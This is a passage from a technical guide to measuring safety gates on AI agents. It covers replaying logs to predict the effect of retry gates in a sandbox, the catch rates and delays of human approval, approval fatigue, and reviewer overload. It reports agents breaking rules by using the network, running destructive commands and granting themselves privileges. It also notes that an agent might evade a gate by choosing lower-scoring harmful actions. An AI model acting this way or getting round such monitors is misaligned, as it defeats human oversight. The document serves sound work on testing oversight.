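With a retry gate, the agent would receive a refusal and choose what to do next. A log recorded without the gate contains no such refusals, so it can't show how the agent would respond. If the gate would have refused the third action, the fourth action in the log is a poor guide, because the agent chose it after the third had gone ahead. *The Replay Gap* (2026), a study of switching between AI models during a run, warns that simple replay ignores how changing a decision changes the situations that follow. Statisticians often correct for this by giving more weight to logged cases that resemble the new situation. This rarely works for agents, because they write their actions as free text and the log is unlikely to contain the ones they would take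 after the change.

However, a run doesn't need repeating if the agent broke a rule before the gate would have refused an action, because it can't end in an acceptable success whatever the agent does after the refusal.

### When an old log stops being a guide

Replay, like a live comparison, works only if nothing changes except the gate. The users and the way the model runs must stay as they were when the operator recorded the log. An operator that installs a new model along with the gate can learn little from the old log. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the recorded inputs and random seeds from 99 runs, it reproduced none of them, while the original model reproduced all 99.

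The method also assumes that the agent does not anticipate the gate. An agent whose instructions mention a gate may behave differently from the start, as may an agent that knows its budget. Zhao and colleagues ran the same 400 tasks with no gate, with a stopping gate that the agent didn't know about, and with the same gate announced in the agent's instructions. The unannounced gate stopped 153 runs, about as many as replay predicted, but the announced gate stopped 181.

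That difference of seven percentage points would mean 14 more stopped tasks a week for the invented company. Safety did not visibly improve, since harm occurred in ten runs under each of the three conditions. The extra text might have changed the agent's behaviour for some reason other than anticipation. Either way, an operator that intends to tell its agent about a gate needs a log, or at least a sample of new runs, in which the agent has the same instructions it will have with the gate.

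### Two retry gates and 7,200 runs

The main test used ControlArena, software from the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research for testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer. The agent, Qwen3.5-27B, attempted 7,200 command-line tasks without a gate. About 34% of runs counted as harmful, meaning the agent broke at least one of four rules. The rules forbade using the network, changing files outside two permitted folders, running destructive commands outside those folders, and giving itself extra privileges.

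Zhao and colleagues used this one log to assess two retry gates, the second with a lower threshold and therefore stricter. Each allowed two retries. They decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show, at 95% confidence for each condition, that harm would occur in at most 25% of runs and that the agent would complete at least 37% of tasks. The results were:

| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
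| Runs with a refusal | 14% | 41% |
| Harm, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm, from the log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm, in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision from the log alone | None possible | None possible |
| Decision from the log and reruns | Decline | Approve |
| Decision from live runs | Decline | Approve |

In each range from the log, the low end is for an agent that gives up after a refusal, and the high end is for one that breaks a rule whenever it has a step left. Both ranges include 25%, so the log alone was not enough to make either decision. The range is wider for the stricter gate because that gate would have refused something in more runs.

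Gate 2 would have refused nothing in 4,271 of the 7,200 runs, and 387 of those 4,271 were harmful. In another 92 runs, the refusal came at the last permitted step, so there was nothing left to rerun, and 23 of those had already caused harm. The researchers restored the other 2,837 runs to the moment before the refused action, refused it and let the agent continue with the gate in place. Of these, 730 were harmful. The estimated share of harmful runs with gate 2 is therefore (387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200, or 15.8%.

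The researchers fixed their predictions, and an acceptable margin of 1.5 percentage points, before they looked at the live results. Both predictions were within one point of the live figure, but live harm was slightly higher than predicted for both gates. It was also higher in two smaller tests, one with a weaker agent and one with a simulated airline, but these differences were small enough to be chance. An operator should be wary of approving a gate whose predicted harm is only just under the operator's limit.

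The reruns also predicted task success well. With gate 2, the lower limit on the share of tasks completed was 38.9% in the reruns and 39.0% in the live runs. The decision rule only sets a minimum, so to find the usefulness cost, an operator would compare the estimated success rate with the gate to the rate in the original log, counting only acceptable successes in both.

Treating every refusal as the end of the run would have been simpler, but it would have led to two wrong decisions. This shortcut puts harm with gate 1 at 24.45%, just low enough for approval if the operator ignores the uncertainty, and task success with gate 2 at 33.4%, which is too low. The operator would install gate 1, which allows too much harm, and reject gate 2, which meets both conditions. The shortcut leaves out everything the agent does after a refusal, including the tasks it then completes.

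### What the reruns cost

The reruns for both gates took 31,706 calls to the agent's model, 15% of the number used to test both gates live on all 7,200 tasks. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a smaller live test would have been enough. Zhao and colleagues calculated in hindsight that about 2,200 live runs per gate would lead to the correct decision on both gates roughly nine times in ten. The reruns used half as many calls as this smaller test would have needed.

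Even that saving depends on the operator already having the log. Producing the log took 102,779 calls, and counting those, the smaller live test needs less than half as many calls as the log and reruns together. The method therefore makes most sense for an operator whose log builds up through everyday work. That operator can use the same log for several proposed gates and make only new reruns for each.

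### What to record in advance

For a stopping gate, the operator should record each action's monitor score, whether the action broke a rule and what it cost, along with how the run ended. The operator can leave out anything that can be reliably worked out later. In the airline test, the database's state depended only on the agent's tool calls, so the researchers could recover the timing of harm in all 1,200 runs by rechecking the calls.

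It also helps to record the log with the loosest gate that is safe, because an operator can then replay stricter gates on it. A log recorded with a strict gate doesn't show what would have happened if the refused actions had gone ahead.

Retry gates also require saved states, but the operator needs to save one only before an action that scores higher than all earlier ones, and only if that score is above the lowest threshold the operator might consider. In the four-action run, no state is needed before the fourth action, because any gate that refuses its score of 0.30 would already have refused the earlier action that scored 0.97. Zhao and colleagues saved 16,456 states, which took up 441 gigabytes. They calculated that this rule would have required 6,332 states and 173 gigabytes to estimate harm.

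A saved state has to include everything that could affect what the agent does next. *ExpGuard* (2026), a method for detecting stored memories that mislead an agent, restores the task, the files and environment, the settings of the agent and its tools, and the agent's other memories. *SWE-Residual* (2026), a test of how coding agents cope with work that another agent left unfinished, also preserves running programs and starts each new run from its own copy of the saved state. *ExpGuard* allows multiple reruns from the same state, but Zhao and colleagues needed only one rerun per run because they wanted an average over thousands of tasks.

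Mistakes in restoring the state affect only the runs that need a rerun. If these mistakes change the chance of harm by at most five percentage points in each rerun, and 41% of runs need one, they shift the overall estimate by at most about two points. If the predicted harm is less than two points below the operator's limit, more reruns can't settle the decision, because the error may be the same in all of them.

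### From a sandbox to live systems

A business is much harder to restore to an earlier state than a sandbox. The invented company can copy its own customer database, but it can't return a supplier's stock to last Tuesday's level or ask a customer to answer the same email again. *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes a partial solution that sets the clock back for records that no longer change, supplies a frozen copy of data that does change, and creates test records for the agent to modify. If the agent calls a tool outside this prepared set, the call reaches the live system, and the result looks like an ordinary wrong answer. The operator should block and count these calls, because the failures they cause could be mistaken for tasks lost to the gate.

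An inaccurate starting point can badly distort the estimate. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a task partway through and broke a rule in 11.5% of runs. The rate was 17.8% when they tested the second agent from a clean start, and about 12% when they started it from a saved copy of the first agent's work.

The estimate also depends more on reruns when tasks are longer, because the gate would change more of the logged runs. In a test with up to 40 steps, a retry gate would have left 77% of runs unchanged after the first step but only 57% by the end.

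The agents in these tests came from one family of models and were not trying to evade oversight. An agent trying to evade it might respond to a refusal by looking for a harmful action that scores lower, and reruns of a cooperative agent would not reveal this. The checks on restored states covered only files, and the simulated airline was the only setting with customers. The method's success in these tests is a good reason to try it elsewhere, but the harm and success rates are weak evidence about another company's agent.

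A small live trial can at least reveal a badly wrong prediction. The invented company expects its new gate to refuse something in a quarter of tasks, so about 25 of 100 live tasks should have a refusal, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 34. If 40 tasks have a refusal, the agent or its work has probably changed since the company recorded the log, and the predicted loss of four successes a week is no longer reliable.

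## Measuring the cost and the catch rate of human approval

A human approval gate takes staff time and delays the agent, and it protects the operator only if the reviewer checks properly. An operator therefore has to measure both how long approvals take and how many harmful actions reviewers refuse.

### What to time

An approval request waits until a reviewer notices it. The reviewer then reads it, decides, and takes a moment to get back to their own work. The time spent reading and deciding counts as both human time and delay, because the agent is idle until it gets an answer. The initial wait counts only as delay, and the time spent getting back to work counts only as human time.

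Suppose the invented company's agent asks for five approvals in each of its 200 weekly tasks, and each approval takes one minute of a person's time, including the interruption. That adds up to 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours a week. If each request also waits ten minutes before anyone looks at it, every task finishes almost an hour late. The company spends the 17 hours whatever the tasks are, but the delay matters only when someone needs the result sooner.

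The operator can log when the agent sent each request, when the reviewer opened it and when the reviewer answered. Without the opening time, a request that sat unnoticed for ten minutes looks like one that took ten minutes to decide. The agent's log doesn't show how much the requests interrupt the reviewer's other work. To estimate that, the operator could give staff approval duty on randomly chosen days and compare how much of their other work they finish on days with and without it.

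### How long approvals take

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant. Over a scripted day of emails, travel and shopping, the assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per prompt. At that speed, the invented company's 1,000 weekly approvals would take just over two hours instead of 17. However, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had no other work to return to.

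Reducing the number of prompts may save proportionally less time. For another group, an AI model allowed eight of the 18 actions and asked the participant about the other ten. These participants saw 44% fewer prompts but spent only 16% less time, because each prompt took them longer, about 12 seconds. The model had probably removed the easy decisions. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and then saw about 11 prompts each. After including the time they took to set the rules, Yan found no reliable saving compared with asking participants about every action.

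The evidence on idle time is less direct. In *TraceLab* (2026), researchers analysed logs of their own work with two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. During many of these waits, the agent had finished and the user was reading the answer or doing something else. For Codex, the researchers also measured how long each tool call lasted beyond the tool's own running time, a gap that includes any wait for approval. The median gap was 0.13 seconds, and the longest 1% were ten seconds or more. The researchers suspect that approvals caused many of the long gaps, but they could not confirm this from their logs.

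*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) covers 35,037 everyday coding sessions. In the median session, the model and its tools were working only 20% of the time, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. The causes included waiting for approval, for other agents and for further instructions. To measure how much idle time an approval gate causes, an operator therefore has to log the reason for each pause.

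Long waits also increase spending. Caching makes it cheaper for the model to reread the conversation, but the provider keeps the cached copy for a limited time. In the *TraceLab* logs, it was sometimes gone after five minutes and almost always after an hour. At the prices listed there for GPT-5.5, rereading 100,000 tokens costs 5 cents from the cache and 50 cents without it. If 50 of the invented company's requests waited over an hour, the extra 45 cents for each would add about $22 to its weekly bill. *TraceLab* estimates that keeping the cache through every pause for the user would have cut the researchers' own bill by at most 12.8%.

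The delay from human approval often matters little. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) took a detailed look at 20 agents in everyday use, and only five had to respond in real time. The other 15 could take minutes or longer, and for seven of these a person already reviewed the work on a relaxed schedule.

### Why time means little without the catch rate

A reviewer who approves every request immediately takes hardly any time and stops nothing. Suppose ten of the invented company's 1,000 requests are harmful. Reviewers who spend eight seconds on each request refuse two of the ten, while reviewers who spend a minute refuse six. The slower reviewers need 14 more hours a week and stop four more harmful actions. A company that compared only the hours would choose the faster reviewers without knowing that they miss more harmful requests.

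People also make false blocks. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. At the same rate, the invented company's reviewers would refuse 58 harmless requests a week.

Real harmful requests are too rare to give a quick estimate of the catch rate, so an operator can mix test requests into the normal ones. The reviewer sees a dangerous command, but the software won't run it even if the reviewer approves it. These tests should appear at random times of day and about as rarely as is practical, since reviewers who expect them will look harder. With 50 tests and a catch rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

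### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic published a large test of this kind in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

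The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's figures imply the following overlap:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

A gate that required approval from both the classifier and these testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Reviewers might do better if the classifier left them only a few difficult requests, but Anthropic did not test this.

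The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the commands at random points. If they came later in sessions with more prompts, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

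The sample is large enough that chance could move the 13.6% by only about two points, but the test has more serious limitations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose. They may also have known too little about the project to recognise what was out of place. Anthropic doesn't report false-block figures for either side, so the test doesn't show how much legitimate work each would have stopped. The company was also testing its own product against the method it was about to replace.

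Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison involves real work, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The flagged sessions may also differ from typical sessions in different ways under each mode.

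### Independent tests of human reviewers

People caught far more in other tests, although none of these tests closely resembles Anthropic's:

| Test | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Browser game | About 34% | About 66% | Not published |
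| Forbidden sequences, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Forbidden sequences, prompt explaining consequences | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% |

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from over 40,000 plays of the browser game, in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The game's developer stresses that it is not an academic study. The players also knew that threats were coming, unlike the people in Anthropic's study.

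The tests with forbidden sequences, from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), involve actions that may be harmless alone but harmful after what the agent has already done. People refused more of the harmful requests when the prompt gave them more information, but they also wrongly blocked a few more safe ones. Most of the improvement came from the facts themselves. When participants received the same facts as a plain log of events, they refused 67.5% of the harmful requests, and the further gain from the better layout could be due to chance.

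Reviewers caught roughly 60% of harmful actions in these tests, so the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's study doesn't hold in general. It may still hold when harmful requests are rare, as they were in that study. In these tests, a third to a half of the requests were harmful, and a reviewer who has just refused one has good reason to read the next carefully. Dangerous requests are probably even rarer in most companies than in Anthropic's study, so 13.6% may be a better estimate for an operator than 60%.

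Yan's results partly support the finding that software flags more overreaching actions than people refuse. The model that screened actions for one group flagged all seven overreaching actions and three of the 11 required ones. It then left the decision to the participants, who approved 46% of the overreaching actions. But this was only one model judging 18 actions, and some of the approvals may have been deliberate. Among participants who decided on every action themselves, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome. If that call is excluded, these participants refused 68% of the overreaching actions.

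### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the prompts for individual actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading, and Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% was only slightly lower. But a high approval rate is also what an operator should expect from careful reviewers if nearly all requests are harmless:

approval rate = 1 − p × c − (1 − p) × f,

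where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false-block rate. If 1% of requests are harmful and there are no false blocks, reviewers who catch nothing approve 100% and reviewers who catch everything approve 99%. A rate of 97% is compatible with either, depending on how many harmless requests the reviewers refuse.

OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approves even more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the reviewer, a separate agent that decides on actions that would take Codex outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI, it approves around 99% of them, and boredom can't explain that rate because the reviewer isn't human.

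Self-reports are better evidence of inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest. That difference is small enough to be chance, so developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions.

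*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee found reading every request exhausting, and another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These figures may well be too favourable, since a small preliminary study in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people can describe lapses in their oversight but may not notice them as they happen.

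The browser game gives some evidence of fatigue. Players missed fewer threats after the first few commands and then more towards the end, however long the session was, but they may have been rushing to beat the clock. An operator would have to place its test requests at random and compare each reviewer's early and late results to separate fatigue from haste and from differences between people. The distinction matters at fairly ordinary workloads, since two people sharing the invented company's 1,000 weekly approvals would each see 100 a day and pass the 50th around midday.

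### Plan rejections and extra pull requests

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual actions, so they are evidently not approving plans out of habit. But the 39% is not a catch rate, because users may reject a plan for solving the wrong problem or being too complicated as well as for being dangerous. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

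Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes for others to review). This doesn't measure the effect of removing manual approval, because enthusiastic users and people whose tasks are easy to automate may be more likely to choose auto mode. If the developers who adopted it already submitted ten pull requests a week and the others submitted eight, the adopters would be 25% ahead even if auto mode changed nothing. A pull request also isn't necessarily an acceptable success, since the reviewer may reject it.

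An operator could estimate the causal effect by randomly assigning developers, or weeks, to manual or automated approval and counting the changes reviewers accept. Until someone publishes such a test, the better-supported claim is that automated approval reduces interruptions. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, and OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often with its automated reviewer. A 200-fold reduction would leave the invented company with five approvals a week, saving almost 17 hours if each approval takes a minute but about two hours if each takes eight seconds.

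### Approving actions, plans or finished work

A person can also approve a plan before the agent starts or review the result after it finishes. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers already do both, and that they also set limits in advance and watch the agent work.

Of these, only approving each action can stop a single deletion or payment just before it happens. It needs the most decisions, and each prompt shows only a small part of the task. The browser game included commands such as "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside address. Players still missed 52.5% of such commands, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to leak data or run hostile code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human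 Interaction Problem* notes that some tools reduce the number of decisions by grouping related actions into one prompt or by accepting one approval for a whole session. Session approval saves more time, but it covers actions that the agent hasn't yet proposed.

Approving plans instead of individual actions takes one decision per task. If the invented company's staff took three minutes to read each plan, they would spend ten hours a week on 200 plans instead of 17 on 1,000 actions, and the agent would wait once per task instead of five times. But the approval covers only what the agent intends to do. The agent may propose a sensible plan to merge duplicate customer records and then merge the wrong ones. The operator can require a new approval when the agent departs from the plan. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% told Wu and colleagues that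 they wanted this kind of check, compared with 34% of the others.

Reviewing finished work doesn't hold up the agent during the task, but it comes too late to prevent irreversible actions. It suits software development because a proposed change usually has no effect on the live product until someone accepts it. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, the median accepted fix waited 1.2 hours and the median rejected one 24.3 hours. A quarter of the rejections took over a week, some because the agent's own software closed the request after seven days without activity. Reviewers may have spent only minutes of the waiting time on each fix.

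A reviewer who checks only the result can also miss harmful actions along the way. If an agent reads a password file while fixing a bug, the finished code may show no trace of it. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they log or audit their agents' actions, and reading the full record of a run is slow. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a better display of an agent's actions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. An operator that measured only review time or reviewers' confidence would have counted the display as a clear success.

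None of these studies compares all three kinds of approval on the same tasks. Until one does, operators could reasonably approve plans, review results, and require approval of single actions only for the few that nobody can undo. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and an engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns auto mode off for such work and checks every call by hand. Operators should test the catch rate for these high-stakes actions too. In the practitioner survey, 77% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

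### When a person helps the agent finish

Human approval can also raise an agent's success rate, because a reviewer who refuses an action can explain what the agent should do instead. On a long task, a correction at the tenth step may prevent a hundred wasted steps. There is less evidence of this benefit for human approval than for automated gates. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) cites Co-Gym, a system for testing people and agents together on simulated and real tasks, as evidence that such collaboration helps. The developers who step in when an agent has misunderstood them presumably rescue some tasks, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how many.

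An operator can measure the effect of reviewers' corrections by running the same tasks with two versions of the gate, one in which the reviewer can only approve or refuse and one in which the reviewer can also write a short correction. Suppose the invented company's agent achieves 140 acceptable successes a week without a gate, 136 with the first version and 144 with the second. The corrections would then add eight successes a week, turning a loss of four into a gain of four. If writing them took three hours a week, each extra success would take about 22 minutes of staff time, which is worthwhile only if doing the task by hand takes longer.

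## Reviewer capacity and the queue for approval

The delay from human approval depends heavily on how busy the reviewers are. A reviewer with spare time answers most requests almost at once, but one who is nearly fully occupied can keep agents waiting for a long time, even if each decision takes no longer to make. An operator that measures the delay in a quiet month can therefore badly underestimate the delay in a busy one.

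### How the delay grows near full capacity

Review capacity is the number of approvals that the available reviewers can decide per hour. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals),

where arrivals are the requests per hour. A reviewer who can decide 60 requests an hour would produce these delays:

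| Requests per hour | Share of capacity used | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 48 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour |
| 60 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

The decision takes one minute on average at every request rate, so at 57 requests an hour the other 19 minutes are waiting. Requests bunch together by chance, and the reviewer can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. With little spare capacity, each bunch takes a long time to clear. If 30 extra requests arrive at once, the reviewer needs about an hour to clear them when requests normally arrive at 30 an hour, and about five hours when they arrive at 54 an hour.

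The formula assumes a single reviewer who does nothing else and takes requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that none is withdrawn. Decision times follow an exponential distribution, with many short decisions and a few long ones. The result is a long-run average, and individual waits vary widely. At 54 requests an hour, one request in 20 takes more than half an hour.

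Real decision times may vary less or more than this. If every decision took exactly one minute, the average time in the system at 54 requests an hour would drop from 10 minutes to 5.5. If nine decisions in ten took 30 seconds and the tenth took five and a half minutes, the average decision would still take a minute, but the average time in the system would rise to about 16 minutes. An operator should therefore log the length of each decision and look at the long ones as well as the average.

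The invented company's agent makes 1,000 requests in a 40-hour week, or 25 an hour. A full-time reviewer would answer each request in 1.7 minutes on average, including time in the queue, which adds about nine minutes to a task with five approvals. If the workload grew from 200 tasks a week to 456, the reviewer would receive 57 requests an hour and approvals would add 100 minutes to each task. At 480 tasks a week, the queue would never reach a stable length.

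An agent that waits at each gate can't send another request until the reviewer answers. If the company runs at most ten tasks at a time, no more than ten requests can be waiting, however overloaded the reviewer is. The rest of the delay falls on tasks that haven't started, so the company has to measure delay from when staff hand over a task, not from when the agent starts it.

The formula also leaves out how reviewers react to a long queue. A reviewer who can carefully decide 60 requests an hour can click through 450 by spending eight seconds on each. This clears the queue but may remove much of the protection. A capacity figure is useful only if the operator measures it at a speed at which reviewers still catch harmful requests.

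### A company that set out to double its output

Most evidence of what happens when AI output exceeds what reviewers can handle comes from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, first released July 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Developers had AI coding tools without spending limits. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

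Output roughly doubled, from 21.2 pull requests per active developer a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with software:

| Share of pull requests with | Initially | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
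| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The change was larger in absolute numbers because the volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. About nine times as many pull requests had no human review. The number with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled.

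The overall delay gives a misleading picture of the queue. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge reached 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. But for pull requests that received a written human comment, it was about 63 hours before the surge, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall time fell because more changes bypassed careful human review. Operators should therefore report approval delays separately for requests that a person examined, requests that a person approved without careful examination and requests that no person saw.

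The company labels the pull requests it attributes to AI, which made up about 90% of the total by the end. After the goal was in place, these took about 20% longer from first human review to merging or closing than other pull requests by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments but needed no more rounds of revision. Most of the extra time came after a reviewer first responded. In the simple queue, all the extra time comes before the reviewer starts, so the study supports the general point about overload better than it supports the formula.

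Only part of this evidence is causal. He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after they began using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. They estimate an immediate gain of about 12%, which is causal if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. The size of the gain is uncertain. When the researchers summarised the whole gain as a single step, estimates ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two strictest were not significant at the 5% level. The same kind of comparison suggests that adopting AI raised a developer's average review time by about 12%.

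Output rose further as developers used AI more, but this is a correlation, and more productive developers may use AI more. The 20% delay is also a correlation, since developers may have given AI changes that were harder to review in ways that size doesn't capture. The fall in human review is a trend at one company, with no comparison group. It coincided with the surge in volume, but the company might have moved some review to software anyway.

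### Why flat revert rates don't settle the question of quality

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it would probably have risen if overloaded reviewers had let many more faults through. Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of an AI-labelled change than after other changes, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests they were busier overall, with no clear sign of a shift towards repairs.

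He and colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. A team reverts a change only when somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo it instead of patching it. Developers may also have used AI for safer changes, and rapid growth in new work dilutes the share of reverts. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble for a year. The measure is even weaker for rare, serious harm, because ten disastrous changes among tens of thousands would hardly affect the revert rate but could outweigh all the time the company saved.

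Human review has not declined everywhere. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which stayed at about 14%. However, in about 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than human work depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. Operators of approval gates face the same question when the person who gave the agent its task also approves its actions.

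### Who does the extra work

An agent can produce a change with little effort and leave a reviewer to work out what it is for and whether it is safe. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. The survey drew some respondents from projects known to use coding agents, so these shares may be higher than in the profession as a whole.

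Many reviewers push work back to the author. Two thirds of respondents wait for the automated tests to pass before they review an AI-written change, and 57% require a clear description. When the description is vague or generic, 65% are more likely to postpone or skip the review. These rules reduce the reviewer's load, but they give authors more work and delay some reviews. An operator that counts only reviewers' hours would miss the extra work and the delay.

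*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that an AI reviewer alone does not solve the problem. The researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half felt they now more often fell short of the thoroughness they wanted.

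Most respondents had used AI for reviewing, and 68% of those asked said it made them faster. But no measure of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because developers with the longest queues were most likely to try it. The survey can't separate that explanation from any effect of the tool. Only about 9% of the people invited took part.

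*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), from the same month, comes closer to a causal answer. The study tracked maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, across 3,937 open-source projects, and compared 689 who began using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer with others who had not yet started. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and handled about 14% more review comments on each.

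Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below the comparison group's, while those from automated accounts kept rising. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules and were not AI agents. The estimates are causal only if the workload of maintainers who switched on an AI reviewer would otherwise have followed the same trend as everyone else's. That may not hold, since maintainers who expect a busy period have more reason to switch one on.

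In the study, a Copilot review was associated with about a 4% higher chance of being merged at any given moment for human-written pull requests, and about a 21% lower chance for those from automated accounts. Some changes can therefore be handled faster even if the maintainer has more work.

A small increase in requests can greatly lengthen the wait for a decision when a reviewer is already busy. If the reviewer in the first table received 10% more requests than the current 54 an hour and worked no faster, the average time to a decision would rise from 10 minutes to 100. Copilot Reviewer gives advice, but a human maintainer still makes the final decision on every pull request, so the tool can shorten each decision but doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

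### From finished changes to single actions

Code review is only a partial guide to approval gates because it checks finished work. It doesn't hold up an agent in the middle of a task, and a team can often undo a bad change after merging it. The delays in hours and the flat revert rates therefore tell an operator little about how much a gate on single actions would reduce an agent's usefulness or what it would prevent.

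The way reviewers coped with overload is more likely to carry over to the approval of single actions. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each person did barely any more careful reviews when the load doubled. Reviewers of single actions can keep up even more easily, because one click clears a request, and their attention may already be falling over a long session.

An operator can check whether reviewers become less careful under load by comparing busy hours with quiet ones. If reviewers decide much faster when the queue is long, or stop giving reasons for refusals, the measured delay understates the problem. Adding test requests that should be refused, at random in both busy and quiet hours, would show whether reviewers also catch fewer of them when busy.

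### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the invented company has grown to 456 tasks a week, and its single reviewer receives 57 requests an hour. The table compares five remedies using figures calculated from the queue model and assumptions explained below, not measured in a trial.

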